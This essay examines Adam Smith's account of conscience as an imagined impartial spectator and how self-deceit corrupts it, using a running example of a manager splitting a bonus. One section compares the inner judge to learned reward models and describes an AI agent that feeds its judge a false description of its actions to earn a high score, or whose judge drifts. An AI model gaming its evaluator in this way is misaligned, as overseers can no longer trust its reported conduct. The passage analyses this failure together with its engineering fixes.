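# Self-deceit and whether an imagined impartial judge can be corrupted by the person it judges

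## The imagined judge: where it comes from and what it does

The impartial spectator is an imagined onlooker, well informed and with no stake in the matter, through whose eyes a person judges their own conduct. Adam Smith (1723–1790), the Scottish philosopher now better known for *The Wealth of Nations*, based his account of conscience on this figure, which he also called "the man within the breast". He presented the account in his first book, *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, which he published in 1759 and revised heavily near the end of his life.

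Courts keep the judge separate from the accused so that the accused cannot choose the evidence or rewrite the law. Smith's imagined judge, however, exists only in the mind of the person being judged, who supplies all the evidence, knows the law only as they remember it, and wants to be acquitted. In October 1759 Smith sent a friend a draft revision, now in the *Correspondence of Adam Smith*, which warns that the judge within is often "in danger of being corrupted" by selfish passions. He used the term "self-deceit" for bending or avoiding the judge's verdict on oneself.

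Suppose a manager has 100 bonus points to split between herself and a colleague. Each point is worth the same money to either of them, and they did equally good work. She wants more than 50 points, but she also wants to feel that she has been fair. Nobody else will review the split, so only the onlooker she imagines could object if she took 70 points and gave him 30.

### From judging others to judging oneself

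Smith began with how people judge each other, which he explained through sympathy. The word now suggests pity, but Smith used it for sharing any feeling, including joy and anger, by imagining oneself in the other person's situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Adam Smith's Moral and Political Philosophy* calls this a projective account and contrasts it with the contagion account of Smith's friend David Hume, in which feelings pass between people roughly as one vibrating string sets off the next. Smith's theory depends on this difference, because if I simply catch your feeling, I have no ground for criticising it. If I imagine how I would feel in your place, I may come up with a different feeling from yours, or with a feeling where you have none, as people do when they grieve for a gravely ill infant who does not understand its own danger. That gap lets a spectator judge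 whether a feeling suits its situation.

On this view, approving of someone's feeling means finding that you can go along with it. Suppose the manager keeps 90 points and her colleague is furious. A bystander imagines getting 10 points for equal work, feels some of the same anger, and approves of the colleague's. If the colleague were furious at an even split, the bystander would imagine being in his place but be unable to share his anger, and so would not approve of it. A spectator's feeling never exactly matches the original, because an imagined injury hurts less than a real one. So spectators work their feelings up and the people concerned tone theirs down, and Smith thought that much of virtue grows out of this mutual adjustment.

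In July 1759 Hume objected to Smith's apparent view that sympathy is always pleasant. If it were, he wrote, a hospital would be better entertainment than a ball. AdamSmithWorks' *A Brief History of the Editions of TMS* (2020) quotes the letter. In reply, Smith separated two things he had run together. The feeling the spectator comes to share may be painful, but the spectator's awareness that this feeling matches the other person's is always pleasant, and approval consists in that awareness. He compared the agreement to two notes, each harsh alone, that make a pleasing chord. His reply also matters for conscience, because if approval is the perception of a match, then anyone who can adjust either side of the comparison can produce approval.

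Smith thought that a person who grew up entirely alone could no more think about the beauty or ugliness of their own mind than of their own face. They would have desires and fears, but their attention would go to the things they desired and feared. Other people act as a mirror, because their faces and behaviour show when they sympathise with one's feelings and when those feelings disgust them. In Smith's account, children first criticise other people, then discover that others criticise them just as freely, and then begin to wonder whether the criticism is deserved. To find out, they have to look at their own conduct as they would look at a stranger's.

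At this point, Smith writes, "I divide myself, as it were, into two persons". One examines and judges the conduct of the other, the agent. Smith had a courtroom in mind. In the 1759 draft he called the agent "the pannel", the Scots law term for the accused, which became "person judged of" in the later printed text. The manager divides herself this way by picturing someone who has seen both work records and the proposed split, and who cares equally little about either employee. She then asks whether that person could go along with her wish for 70 points. If not, she has a verdict against herself and a reason for the discomfort that comes with it.

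Smith added that the judge cannot be the same as the person judged in every respect, any more than a cause can be the same as its effect. This establishes that self-judgment takes two roles, but not that two independent parties fill them. The manager who wants the points is also the one who imagines the onlooker, with the same memory and the same wishes.

### Why the judge is more than public opinion

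Smith first faced a different objection, from Gilbert Elliot of Minto, a Scottish politician who wrote to him soon after *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* came out. The letter has not survived, but D. D. Raphael and A. L. Macfie, the editors of the book's Glasgow edition, infer from Smith's answer that Elliot asked how conscience, if it reflects social attitudes, can ever disagree with popular opinion or claim to be better. Smith rewrote part of the book in response for the second edition of 1761. He told Elliot that he wanted to keep his doctrine that self-judgment always refers to the sentiments of some other being, while also showing that a person conscious of acting well can hold out against the disapproval of all mankind.

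In the new passage, Smith describes how children at first try to please everyone they meet, including their parents, teachers and companions. This "impossible and absurd project" fails once they have anything important to manage, because pleasing one person often means disappointing another, and even the fairest conduct will go against somebody's interests. So they learn to imagine a judge between themselves and the people they live with, a person who is neither father, brother nor friend to any of the parties. The idea of this judge comes from real people, but the judge lacks the attachments that make them partial.

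The judge also has better information. Suppose the manager splits the points evenly and the office praises her generosity because it believes she did most of the work. She knows the work was equal and that she gave nothing away. If the office instead believes her colleague did most of it and calls her greedy, she can check the records and stay calm. Real spectators misjudge because they lack facts or have interests of their own, and an imagined spectator need not have either problem. In Smith's terms, a person can appeal from the tribunal of public opinion to a higher one in their own breast.

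Adam Smith explained the correction for partiality by comparing it to eyesight. From his desk, a huge landscape of lawns, woods and distant mountains seemed no bigger than the small window he saw it through. He could compare the mountains with the room only by imagining himself equally far from both, which people do so habitually that they hardly notice. One's own interests look large for the same reason, and the remedy is to view them "with the eyes of a third person" who has no particular connection with either side. Until the manager does this, her extra 20 points seem more important to her than her colleague's missing 20.

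The comparison makes moral misjudgments seem a little easier to discover than they are. Anyone who misjudges the distance to a mountain will find out by walking there, but a manager who misjudges what she deserves may never find out. Raphael and Macfie point out that the man within can be a better witness than real spectators because he has information they lack, and a worse one because the person imagining him may fail to overcome a natural partiality. In the manager's case, both follow from her knowing things that nobody else knows, which allows her to correct her colleagues' mistakes but prevents them from correcting hers.

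In 1761 Smith still conceded that the inner tribunal takes much of its authority from the public whose decisions it reverses. By the sixth edition, in 1790, he trusted popular opinion less and replaced the concession. He now based the authority of real spectators on our wish for praise, and that of the man within on our wish to deserve it. The second part of the AdamSmithWorks history interprets this as Smith's final answer to Elliot. According to this history, the last edition contains a range of impartial spectators, from a stranger who happens to be watching, through conscience, to an ideal observer with almost divine knowledge and benevolence. It cites a line from 1790 that calls the man within the "representative" of the impartial spectator. Smith often used the two names for the same figure, but the distinction is useful because a representative can misreport the views of the party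 he represents.

In the last edition, the inner judge still depended on real people. When everyone around condemns a person, Smith wrote, the imagined spectator seems to give a favourable opinion only "with fear and hesitation". His example was Jean Calas, whom a court in Toulouse had wrongly put to death for the murder of his son, and who in Smith's telling dreaded the disgrace more than the pain. Smith also held that the less certain we are of our own judgment, the more the agreement of others matters to us. Poets can never be sure that a poem is good, so even the feeblest criticism hurts them, and Racine gave up writing for the stage after the cool reception of *Phèdre*. Mathematicians hardly care about others' opinions because they can prove their results. In the manager's case, the principle that equal work deserves equal pay is about as firm as moral principles get. Whether the work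 really was equal is harder to be sure of, like the quality of a poem, so she would do well to listen to someone else on that question.

Interpreters disagree about what kind of theory this is, and the answer affects what "corrupting" the judge could mean. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one prominent reading treats the book as descriptive psychology, an account only of how people do judge. The encyclopedia finds this hard to reconcile with the many moral judgments Smith makes along the way, and holds that for him a careful description of moral judgment was also a guide to judging well. On that view, a corrupted verdict is a mistake. A strict descriptivist could still detect the corruption, without settling what fairness requires, by comparing the manager's verdict on her own 70–30 split with her verdict on a stranger's. If she condemns the stranger and excuses herself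 when the cases are otherwise the same, something other than her usual standard is affecting her judgment.

### Rewards and learned judges in machines

Some terms from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from verdicts on its actions, are useful here. The program, called the agent, tries out actions and receives a number, called the reward, after each one. A training procedure then adjusts the agent's internal settings so that actions that earned high rewards become more likely. The agent doesn't have to enjoy the reward for this to work. The reward function is the part of the system that calculates the reward, and over many rounds it shapes what the agent tends to do.

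Suppose an agent splits 100 points thousands of times. If its reward is the number of points it keeps, it will end up keeping all 100. If the reward function also subtracts two for every point it keeps above 50, keeping 70 earns 70 − 40 = 30, while keeping 50 earns 50, so the agent will settle on an even split. The change comes only from the scoring, since the agent's abilities are the same in both cases.

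Few of the things people care about fit into a formula like that one, so engineers often train a second program to do the scoring. They show people pairs of outcomes, record which outcome in each pair people prefer, and adjust the program until its scores put the outcomes in the same order. This learned judge is usually called a reward model. Engineers use it because it can score cases that no human has looked at, but those scores can be wrong.

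As with Smith's child, many particular verdicts from real people form a general judge, which then works in their absence. But engineers usually keep a learned judge separate from the agent and hold its settings fixed while the agent trains, whereas the human mind has no such separation. An agent would be closer to Smith's case if it contained its own judge and its experience kept changing both. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has proposed that people have an innate reward of roughly this kind, Approval Reward, which responds to the approval of those they admire, even when they only imagine it.

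### Three ways for the judgment to fail

Why would anyone tamper with a judge whose good opinion is worth having only if it is honest? Smith came near this question when he wrote about people who scheme for public praise. A man who has bribed all his judges may win his lawsuit, but the ruling cannot assure him that he was in the right. If he had wanted only that assurance, he would never have paid the bribe, but he also wanted to win. The manager has the same two wishes, but her position is worse because she may manage not to notice that she has tampered with her judge, whereas the litigant remembers the bribe.

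She can end up with 70 points by ignoring a sound judge. She knows, or would know if she stopped to ask, that an impartial onlooker would call for an even split, and she takes the 70 anyway. She either doesn't consult the judge or lacks the will to act on its verdict, and if she does consult it, she will probably feel guilty. In the 1759 draft, Smith described people who seldom consult the judge within and live by the opinion of their companions.

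She can also give the judge false information. She recalls her own late evenings and forgets her colleague's, then asks what an onlooker would think of a 70–30 split between someone who did most of the work and someone who did less. The onlooker approves, which is correct given that evidence. Her standard is still equal pay for equal work. If a third person showed her both work records, the verdict should change.

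Or she can change the judge's standards. She admits that the work was equal, but she has come to think that whoever is responsible for dividing a bonus may fairly keep the larger share. The work records will not help, because she does not dispute them. Only a challenge to the standard itself could help, such as asking whether she would accept the same principle if her colleague were dividing the bonus.

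The same distinctions hold for the agent with a learned judge. The agent may act without regard to the judge's score. It may give a properly working judge a false description of what it did and receive a high score. Or the judge's own settings may shift until an accurate description of a 70–30 split scores as well as one of an even split. An engineer would repair the first fault by making the agent's actions depend on the score, the second by checking the judge's inputs, and the third by restoring the judge from an earlier copy.

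In people the boundaries are less clear. "I handle the difficult clients" may be false, or it may be true but have only recently begun to count as a reason for more pay. The split is 70–30 either way, and the manager may not be able to tell which happened.

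## How passion bends the judge's verdict, in Smith's account

Smith discusses self-deceit in Part III, chapter 4 of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, right after a long chapter on the authority of conscience. He begins by arguing that even when a real and impartial spectator is close at hand, and conscience ought to judge well, our selfish passions are sometimes enough "to induce the man within the breast to make a report" that the facts do not support.

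Suppose the manager, before settling on 70–30, describes her plan to a friend who has no stake in it, and he says it sounds unfair. She later consults the onlooker she imagines, who approves. In VoegelinView's *Adam Smith on Self-Deceit*, the economist Daniel Klein describes the same sequence and remarks that something has gone wrong, though it isn't clear where. The passions may have misled the imagined onlooker, whom Smith calls the man within, or they may have put pressure on him. Her friend could correct a misled onlooker by supplying the missing facts, but that wouldn't correct one who had given in to pressure.

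Smith doesn't settle this explicitly, but his next paragraphs suggest that both things happen, at different times. We examine our conduct when we are about to act and again afterwards. He writes that our views are partial on both occasions, and most partial when impartiality matters most.

### Before the act

To judge herself, the manager has to look at her conduct from the onlooker's position. She tries, but her eagerness for the points keeps pulling her back to her own place, "where every thing appears magnified and misrepresented by self-love". Smith felt no such pull when he corrected for the apparent size of the mountains outside his window. The manager gets only what Smith calls "instantaneous glimpses" of the onlooker's view, and even these are not quite accurate, because she brings some of the passion of her own situation with her.

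For Smith, approval consists in noticing that two feelings match. If the manager carries her own wish for the money into the onlooker she imagines, the onlooker will want her to have it too, and the two feelings will match only because one is a copy of the other. Bréban and Jaffro (2025), in *Rules Within or Without?*, describe this form of self-deceit as ascribing one's "natural view", the disproportionate picture that first impulses give, to the impartial spectator. The manager may have no warning of her mistake, and may even feel scrupulous because she did consult the judge. She still accepts the principle of equal pay for equal work, but her own late evenings look bigger to her than her colleague's.

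Smith credits part of this to the French philosopher Nicolas Malebranche, whose *Search after Truth* appeared in 1674–5. According to Smith, Malebranche says that the passions "all justify themselves" and seem reasonable for as long as we feel them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Malebranche on the Emotions* explains the claim as a feedback loop in which a passion produces judgments that agree with it, and those judgments keep the passion going. Someone who feels dread judges that things are going badly, which gives them more to dread. Passions also support each other, so a desire may be joined by hope, envy and anger, each of which produces its own judgments. The manager wants the points, so she comes to think she has earned them. Once she thinks so, the idea of getting only 50 makes her indignant, and she takes her indignation as a sign that she has a real claim.

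David Hume used the same remark in his *Treatise*. Le Jallé (2012) argues in *Hume, Malebranche, and the Self-Justification of the Passions* that Malebranche meant it as a warning against error, while Hume treated it only as an example of how the mind moves. Smith, like Malebranche, uses it as a warning. He could also have borrowed another part of Malebranche's theory that bears on the inner judge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Malebranche held that the passions work on the imagination, which then keeps presenting things falsely to reason, and that the soul can stop the effects of its passions only through the imagination. The impartial spectator is a product of the imagination, so the manager is trying to correct her partiality with a faculty that it has already affected.

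Fleischacker, in *Self-Deceit and Moral Philosophy*, thinks that knowing about the distortion seldom helps a person correct for it. He points out that Smith describes the whole process in terms of perception, saying that passion discolours our views and magnifies objects. People can know that a feeling distorts what they see and still trust what they see. Fleischacker's example is his wife, who knows that she gets irritable before meals. Most days, when she is hungry, she still insists that something around her really is annoying.

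Fleischacker goes further and argues that the distortion is part of being an agent. Passion moves people to act, and a perfectly dispassionate judge would only watch. Trying to see past one's passions is itself an action, so it too needs a passion to motivate it. If that is right, a person can step outside their own view only for a moment, which roughly matches what Smith says about "glimpses".

Adam Smith seems right that passion makes it difficult to judge ourselves impartially, but the claim is too strong as a general one, since acting may require some passion without much distortion. Smith himself describes a person with long practice in self-command who "almost becomes himself that impartial spectator". The economist Vernon Smith (2025), in *Of the nature of self-deceit*, also gives the chapter a milder reading. He accepts that feeling overwhelms contemplation in the moment of action,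 but he thinks it leads us to follow rules that we have learned without noticing and that serve us well. For example, a manager who has split bonuses evenly for ten years may do it again in a hurry, without any contemplation.

### After the act

Three weeks later, the company has paid the bonuses and the manager's excitement has worn off. Smith thought we can then see our conduct almost as a stranger would, because "the man of to-day" no longer feels what distracted "the man of yesterday". But by then it is too late to change what we did. He says the clearer view often produces nothing but useless regret, and doesn't always keep us from repeating the mistake.

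Usually we don't even get that far. Smith observes that our opinion of our own character depends entirely on what we think of our past conduct. Because it is disagreeable to think ill of ourselves, "we often purposely turn away our view" from whatever would count against us. He compares honest self-examination to operating on one's own body, which takes a bold surgeon with a steady hand. For the manager, self-examination might only require opening a folder, but when she comes across the two work records while looking for something else, she leaves them shut.

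If the doubt keeps coming back, the manager can go over the meeting last spring at which her colleague corrected her in front of a client, and by evening she is angry with him again. Smith describes how we "endeavour by artifice to awaken our old hatreds" to avoid seeing how badly we behaved. This works because a passion seems justified to the person who feels it for as long as it lasts. The manager is now as angry as she was before the act, or angrier, and 30 points may look to her like more than he deserved.

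The word "self-deceit" covers three different operations here. Before the act, she consulted the spectator and got a false answer. By leaving the folder shut, she avoids getting a true one. By reviving her grudge, she makes it safe to consult the spectator again. Bréban and Jaffro distinguish altering the spectator's view from avoiding the spectator's gaze, and they count rekindled resentment as avoidance. I think it fits both descriptions, since she does it to escape a verdict and it works by changing one. It is also the nearest thing in the chapter to corrupting the judge a second time, except that she now rouses the passion deliberately, whereas before the act it came over her. Smith doesn't explain how someone can do this on purpose and still be deceived by it.

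Fleischacker argues that we go to such trouble over something that can't be undone because we have no self apart from the one that shows in our actions, and we know that we don't start afresh each morning. If I was contemptible last month, I am probably contemptible now. People find it hard to do anything, including improve, while they see themselves that way. He also takes Smith's phrase "ashamed and afraid" literally. Shame is the sense that other people despise us. The fear is partly of punishment and partly of having to make amends, which the injured person may refuse to accept. The manager would have to repay 20 points and also face her colleague and perhaps her own boss.

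As a result, Smith writes, we "persevere in injustice, merely because we once were unjust". Next year she may give her colleague 25 points, because an even split would imply that the last split was wrong.

In 1996 Stephen Meardon and Andreas Ortmann modelled Smith's two men as players in a repeated game. The Man Yesterday chooses whether to act properly, the Man Today judges him, and over many rounds the Man Yesterday learns to behave because he anticipates the judgment. If the model is right, anyone who defies the impartial spectator will regret it, preferring the unfair split at first and the fair one later. Bréban and Jaffro draw out a consequence of self-deceit that the two economists had missed. A person who deceives herself may prefer the unfair split at both times, or regret it briefly and then return to it. If the Man Yesterday can count on the Man Today to look away, he has much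 less reason to behave. A conscience that stays clear for years is also little evidence that the original verdict was sound.

Smith's account of the cooler hour fits anger better than it fits money, because anger fades by itself. The manager's interest in the extra 20 points doesn't, because she still has them and, if she judged herself honestly, would conclude that she should give them back. Smith writes that what interested us before the act becomes almost as indifferent to us as it always was to the spectator. That isn't true of her, or of most people who have gained something lasting from an injustice. Their judgment, distorted before the act, can stay distorted afterward, and there may be no clear-sighted interval for them to avoid.

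### Near and distant spectators

The trouble so far has come from inside the manager, but at the end of the previous chapter Smith describes another source, the company she keeps. He says that when we are alone, we overrate both the good we have done and the injuries we have suffered. Talking with a friend improves our temper, and talking with a stranger improves it more. The man within often needs a real spectator to wake him and remind him of his duty, and we learn most from the spectator least inclined to indulge us. Smith advises fortunate people to spend time with those who are independent of them, which for the manager means asking someone whose bonus she doesn't set.

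Smith writes that moral sentiments are most easily corrupted when "the indulgent and partial spectator is at hand" and the impartial one is far away. His first example is war. Only neutral nations could judge the conduct of two hostile ones impartially, and they are so distant that hardly anyone considers their opinion. Each citizen wants the approval of fellow citizens, who share the same hostile passions, and the surest way to please them is to enrage the enemy. So people admire an ambassador who dupes a foreign minister. They think a man who refuses to take an unfair advantage in such dealings is a fool who does not know his business, though he would be loved for it in private life.

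Smith concludes that faction and fanaticism have always been "by far the greatest" corrupters of moral sentiments. Faction is the hostility between parties or sects within one country, and he thought it often more furious than war. Even the fiercest patriot, he says, never seriously asked whether one must keep faith with public enemies, but learned men had often debated whether one must keep faith with rebels or heretics. The few people in a divided nation who keep their judgment have no influence, because both parties despise them for it. "A true party-man hates and despises candour," Smith writes, using "candour" in its older sense of fairness.

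Smith's most telling example is that of party zealots, who attribute all their own prejudices to God and imagine that he shares their hatreds. Elsewhere Smith describes God as the final court of appeal, whose judgments nobody can pervert. But appealing to a higher judge is no protection in itself, because the zealots are still imagining his opinion, and they can no more keep their passions out of it than the manager can keep hers out of the onlooker's.

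Faction also seems likely to keep passions from cooling. A person alone has to work to stay angry, but members of a party can keep each other angry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Malebranche thought that passions spread from person to person through faces, voices and bearing, and that one person's errors could spread across a whole population in this way.

In a milder case, suppose the manager asks the other managers at her firm, all of whom kept the larger share last year, and they tell her that 70 is modest. She doesn't need to shut any folders or revive any grudges. She has checked her verdict against real spectators, as Smith recommends, and the check has made it worse. Having a disinterested friend nearby would improve her chances of judging fairly, but the friend might still fail to correct her, as the opening case shows, because she has to be willing to listen.

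### The argument against a moral sense

Smith uses self-deceit to argue against a rival theory after describing it and before estimating the harm it does. Francis Hutcheson, Smith's professor at Glasgow in the late 1730s, held that people tell right from wrong by a moral sense, a special power of perceiving the beauty or ugliness of passions. Partridge (1992) regards *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* as the first direct criticism and rejection of that theory in the form it had taken since Hutcheson and the third Earl of Shaftesbury.

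Smith implies that we don't judge conduct by a moral sense. A power of perception should judge near things more accurately than distant ones. Our own passions are nearer to us than anything else could be, and we see other people's only from a distance. If we judged by a moral sense, then, we would judge our own conduct better than other people's, but we judge it worse.

Smith's own theory predicts this pattern. People are already outside a stranger's situation when they judge it, but to judge themselves they must first step outside their own. Passion pulls them back in, so this is easier once the passion has cooled.

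Perception does not always improve with nearness, since nobody can read a page pressed against their nose. Smith's own comparisons with the mirror and the mountains count against him here, because in both of them nearness spoils the view. If eyes make such mistakes, a moral sense might make them too. A defender of Hutcheson could add that senses go wrong when something disturbs them, as food tastes odd to a person with a fever. Anger might disturb the moral sense in the same way, especially when people judge their own angry acts. On this version too, people would judge themselves poorly while angry and better afterwards.

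I don't think the argument refutes moral sense theory, but it does give Smith an advantage. Hutcheson's defenders have to add a theory of interference to explain why people judge themselves badly, whereas Smith needs only the account of sympathy he already had. This fits Smith's more general complaint in Part VII that there is no need to suppose a new faculty if sympathy can do everything the faculty was meant to do.

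In the next chapter, Smith calls our moral faculties "a sort of senses" whose objects are our other passions, and says there is no appeal from their verdict, just as there is none from the eye about colour. He is describing their authority over passions such as greed or anger, which he says they have whatever they rest on. The passage is therefore compatible with his account of self-deceit, though it looks like a retreat from it. The manager's conscience can have the right to overrule her wish for the points and still fail to do so on a bad day.

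### Half the disorders of human life

"This self-deceit, this fatal weakness of mankind," Smith concludes, "is the source of half the disorders of human life." That is a large share, and he makes other claims that seem to compete with it, including the one about faction discussed above. In the same chapter as his remarks on faction, he traces "both the misery and disorders of human life" to our habit of overrating the difference between one settled situation and another, such as poverty and riches. Elsewhere he blames our admiration for the rich and powerful. VoegelinView's *Corruption According to Adam Smith* lists nine such sources and jokes that the total has passed 200 percent.

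Revision may explain some of the excess. In a note to the 1790 edition, Smith listed the chapter on admiring the rich and the first four chapters of Part III among those he had altered most, and he may not have checked each superlative against the others. He also used the word "half" freely, as when he says that the pursuit of rank is the end of "half the labours of human life". An essay in VoegelinView quotes this line and suggests that Smith's sources of corruption can overlap, because one may underlie another or because each is a way of viewing the same misconduct.

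Fleischacker defends the estimate in another way. He thinks self-deceit shouldn't be ranked beside greed and cruelty, because it lets people act on them. Few people set out to do something they see as simply greedy. They tell themselves that they deserve the money they are about to cheat their employer out of, or that justice requires the injury they are about to inflict. Afterwards self-deceit hides what they did from them, so they don't reform and can do it again. It also makes them react fiercely to anyone who threatens to expose them, though Fleischacker is unsure how far Smith had this in mind. He has proposed taking "half the disorders" literally and reading Smith's whole account of the self as an attempt to make sense of self-deception.

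If self-deceit is an enabling condition, it can contribute to half of all wrongdoing even when greed, envy and faction contribute to the same acts, so some rival explanations no longer compete with it. A zealot who thinks God shares his hatreds, for example, is surely deceiving himself. Overrating riches is a different error, since it concerns what will make us happy and not whether we have behaved well. Smith tells of a king of Epirus who listed all the conquests he planned and said that he would then relax with his friends over a bottle. A courtier asked what was stopping him from doing so now. The king had misjudged what would make him happy, but he would need self-deceit only when he came to justify the wars.

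Plenty of wrongdoing needs no self-deceit. Smith describes common thieves and highwaymen who have little sense that their conduct is base and feel no remorse, so they have hardly any inner judge to fool. He also describes a man who takes revenge while "secretly conscious" that he is breaking a rule he reveres. This man overrides his inner judge without fooling it. Smith gives no way of counting how many wrongdoers are of these kinds, so his remark that self-deceit is the source of "half the disorders of human life" can't be a measurement. Fleischacker's point about how self-deceit works is a better reason to take the remark seriously, because it doesn't depend on the number.

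Smith supports the estimate with a thought experiment. If we saw ourselves as others see us, or as they would see us if they knew everything, "a reformation would generally be unavoidable", because we could not otherwise endure the sight. But two paragraphs earlier he had said that people who look back clearly often feel only regret, and may repeat the offence. He had also said that the pain of the sight makes us turn away from it. The claim is more plausible if we imagine a lasting view that we cannot escape and that we have before acting as well as after. Even so, a person might adapt to it by ceasing to care, a condition that Smith acknowledged and called the vilest of all states. And if Fleischacker is right that people struggle to act while they despise themselves, the sight might leave some people unable to reform.

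It also matters whose view we get. The other managers already see the 70–30 split and approve of it, so if the manager saw herself through their eyes, she would have no reason to change. In Smith's second version, where others know everything, they would also have the facts they now lack, such as how equal the work was. But knowing the facts would not make them impartial. If they think whoever divides the bonus may keep the larger share, they could still approve. She needs the view of someone both informed and disinterested. That is the impartial spectator again, whom she has to imagine for herself.

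## General rules as a remedy, and the objections to it

Smith writes that nature has not left self-deceit "altogether without a remedy". People watch how others behave and, mostly without noticing, form general rules about what to do and what to avoid. They can then rely on these rules when they can't trust their own view of themselves.

Suppose that years before the manager has any bonus to divide, she hears about a team leader in another department who kept most of a shared bonus. She has nothing to gain or lose, and his conduct disgusts her. Everyone she talks to feels the same, which in Smith's account satisfies her that she sees the matter in the proper light. She dreads being seen that way, so she resolves never to do what he did. After a few more cases, she has a rule that whoever divides a shared bonus should not favour themselves. People form another kind of rule from conduct that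 everyone admires, which is to look for chances to act the same way.

Smith insists that moral verdicts come before the rules. Someone who saw a man murder a trusting friend, and heard the victim complain with his last breath more of the treachery than of the wound, would be horrified without needing to recall a rule against killing the innocent. Smith thought several eminent authors had this order backwards. Because people cite rules when they argue about doubtful cases, these authors supposed that all moral judgment works the way a court does, starting with the law and then asking whether the case falls under it.

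A moral rule, then, is a summary of past verdicts. Bréban and Jaffro compare this with the philosopher John Rawls's "summary view" of rules. A summary of what people disapprove of guides the conduct only of someone who already wants to be virtuous and to avoid vice.

The manager reached her old verdicts when she had no stake in the outcome. Her wish for the points will bias any new verdict she asks the imagined onlooker for on bonus day, but she doesn't have to ask him if she follows her rule. Bréban and Jaffro say that the rules depend on the spectator for their origin but not for their use. Fleischacker thinks their whole function is to spare us from deliberating case by case, because that kind of deliberation makes room for self-deceit. The rule keeps an earlier judgment fixed, much as engineers keep a learned judge's settings fixed while an agent trains.

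Smith's example is a man of furious resentment, who would regard his enemy's death as small compensation for what may have been a very slight provocation. From observing other people, he has learned how horrible such revenge looks, and he has made it an inviolable rule to abstain from it. Smith says that if the man had never considered such an act before, he would have judged it just and "what every impartial spectator would approve of", which means that his inner judge would have permitted the killing.

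The rule may not stop him. Smith describes him as changing his mind every moment, growing calm when he thinks he will obey, and then feeling the rage return. If he finally acts, he does so in a kind of despair, like a man who throws himself over a precipice to escape a pursuer. Even so, the rule has turned a case of self-deceit into one of weakness.

Rules also help people who feel too little. Smith describes a cold-tempered man who owes a great deal to a benefactor but feels hardly any gratitude. If he has been brought up well, he will still visit, speak respectfully and repay the favours, out of reverence for the rule and without hypocrisy. He will miss small kindnesses that a warmer friend would have thought of, so he isn't the best of friends, though Smith thinks he may be the second best. Rules also help when someone is in a bad mood. A friend's polite visit can then seem like an intrusion,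 and only the habit of hospitality keeps the host from being rude. Smith calls this regard for rules the sense of duty, and he thinks most people, being made of "coarse clay", can direct their conduct by nothing else.

### Loose rules and exact ones

The rules of most virtues leave much to judgment. Smith's example is gratitude, whose rules he considers more precise than those of friendship or generosity. The rule that we should return a benefit of equal or greater value as soon as we can seems plain, but it doesn't settle how much you should lend a friend who lent you money when you were in distress, or when, or for how long. Smith says that the rule admits of "ten thousand exceptions". Justice, by contrast, requires me to pay a man exactly the ten pounds I owe him, on the day we agreed or when he asks for it. Smith compares the rules of justice to grammar, and those of the other virtues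 to a critic's advice on writing elegantly.

Konow (2009), in *Adam Smith and Moral Knowledge*, argues that Smith's "exceptions" are problems of interpretation. The rule of gratitude holds everywhere, but someone has to work out what it requires in each case. This helps defend Smith against the charge of moral relativism, but it weakens general rules as a remedy for self-deceit, because the person interpreting the rule usually has something to gain.

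The manager's rule against favouring herself is loose in this way. If she has persuaded herself that she did most of the work, she can take 70 points without thinking she has broken the rule. A cruder rule, that whoever divides a bonus never takes more than half, would not require her to estimate anybody's work. But it would be unfair to her in any year when she did do most of the work. To protect herself against self-deceit, she would have to accept some wrong answers, including some that go against her.

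Smith accepts that drawback for justice, where he says there is no pedantry in sticking fast to the rules, but not for generosity and prudence, where he thinks strict adherence is absurd. It isn't obvious which category a bonus belongs to. As Konow observes, Smith's remarks on justice mostly concern injuries and property. If the firm had promised equal shares, the colleague's 50 points would be like the ten pounds, but if it had left the split to her discretion, she would have only loose rules to follow.

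Rules can also be no better than the verdicts people drew them from. A manager who started at a firm where every manager kept the larger share, and everybody approved, would have formed the opposite rule by the same process. Konow notes that Smith, who condemned slavery and infanticide, conceded that whole societies had once accepted them. Konow proposes doing deliberately what Smith thought people do without noticing. Researchers would describe a case to many people who know the relevant facts and have no stake in it, and collect their judgments individually so that no group could pull its members toward an extreme. The person being judged would no longer gather the verdicts, but she would still have to apply the result to herself.

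### Objections from Butler, Hobbes and Hutcheson

Joseph Butler's sermon *Upon Self-Deceit*, which came a generation before Smith's book, takes its text from the story of King David. David had slept with Bathsheba and brought about the death of her husband, Uriah. The prophet Nathan told him about a rich man with many flocks who took a poor man's only lamb. David was furious with the rich man, and Nathan told him, "Thou art the man."

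David knew plenty of moral rules, and he applied them correctly to a stranger. Butler thought this was typical. In a passage that Bréban and Jaffro quote, he says that the only thing people disregard about moral instruction is that it might be of service "to them in particular". In another, which Fleischacker quotes, he observes that someone may be wrong about everything that concerns himself and have the soundest judgment in all other matters. If partiality works like this, a general rule may even make things worse, since a person can feel righteous for holding it without applying it to himself.

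Bréban and Jaffro think Smith saw the difficulty. He says that rules correct self-love "when they have been fixed in our mind by habitual reflection", and they read the "when" as a necessary condition. A person must not only agree with a rule but also have practised it until it comes to mind automatically, along with the feelings that belong to it.

This is only half an answer, because habit can bring the rule to mind but the manager still has to see that her own case falls under it. David must have condemned murder all his life. According to the Bible, he had Uriah posted where the fighting was fiercest, which let him count the death as an accident of war. The rule against murder is as exact as any, but he avoided applying it to himself by redescribing what he had done. Habit probably works best for acts that are hard to redescribe, such as stabbing an enemy in a rage. David finally saw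 his guilt when another person got him to judge the case while he thought he had no stake in it, and then told him it was his own.

Thomas Hobbes's objection applies to any rule that people set for themselves. He argued that whoever can bind can also release, so "he that is bound to himself only is not bound". If the manager's rule is a promise to herself, she can let herself off on bonus day. Bréban and Jaffro reply that Smith's rules were social from the start. The manager decided to live by her rule, but she didn't invent it. It sums up reactions that she shares with the people around her. She can't cancel it by ignoring it, because they will go on condemning managers who favour themselves whatever she decides.

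They also conclude that one lapse need not make the next more likely, because a social rule stays in force after someone breaks it. By contrast, someone who breaks a private resolution learns that her resolutions are worth little, so economists who treat moral rules as promises to oneself expect each failure to set a precedent.

Smith's remarks on justice fit this only in part. He writes that a man often becomes a villain the moment he begins "to chicane", that is, to quibble with the rule, even in his own heart. A thief tells himself that the rich man will never miss the money. An adulterer tells himself that no harm is done if the husband doesn't find out. After that, Smith says, we may be capable of any enormity. Fleischacker takes this to mean that each violation makes the next one easier. But Smith's warning seems to be about the excuse more than the act. The man of furious resentment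 breaks his rule in horror but doesn't change it. If the manager decides that the rule doesn't cover people who handle difficult clients, she will consult that altered version next year, even though everyone else's is unchanged.

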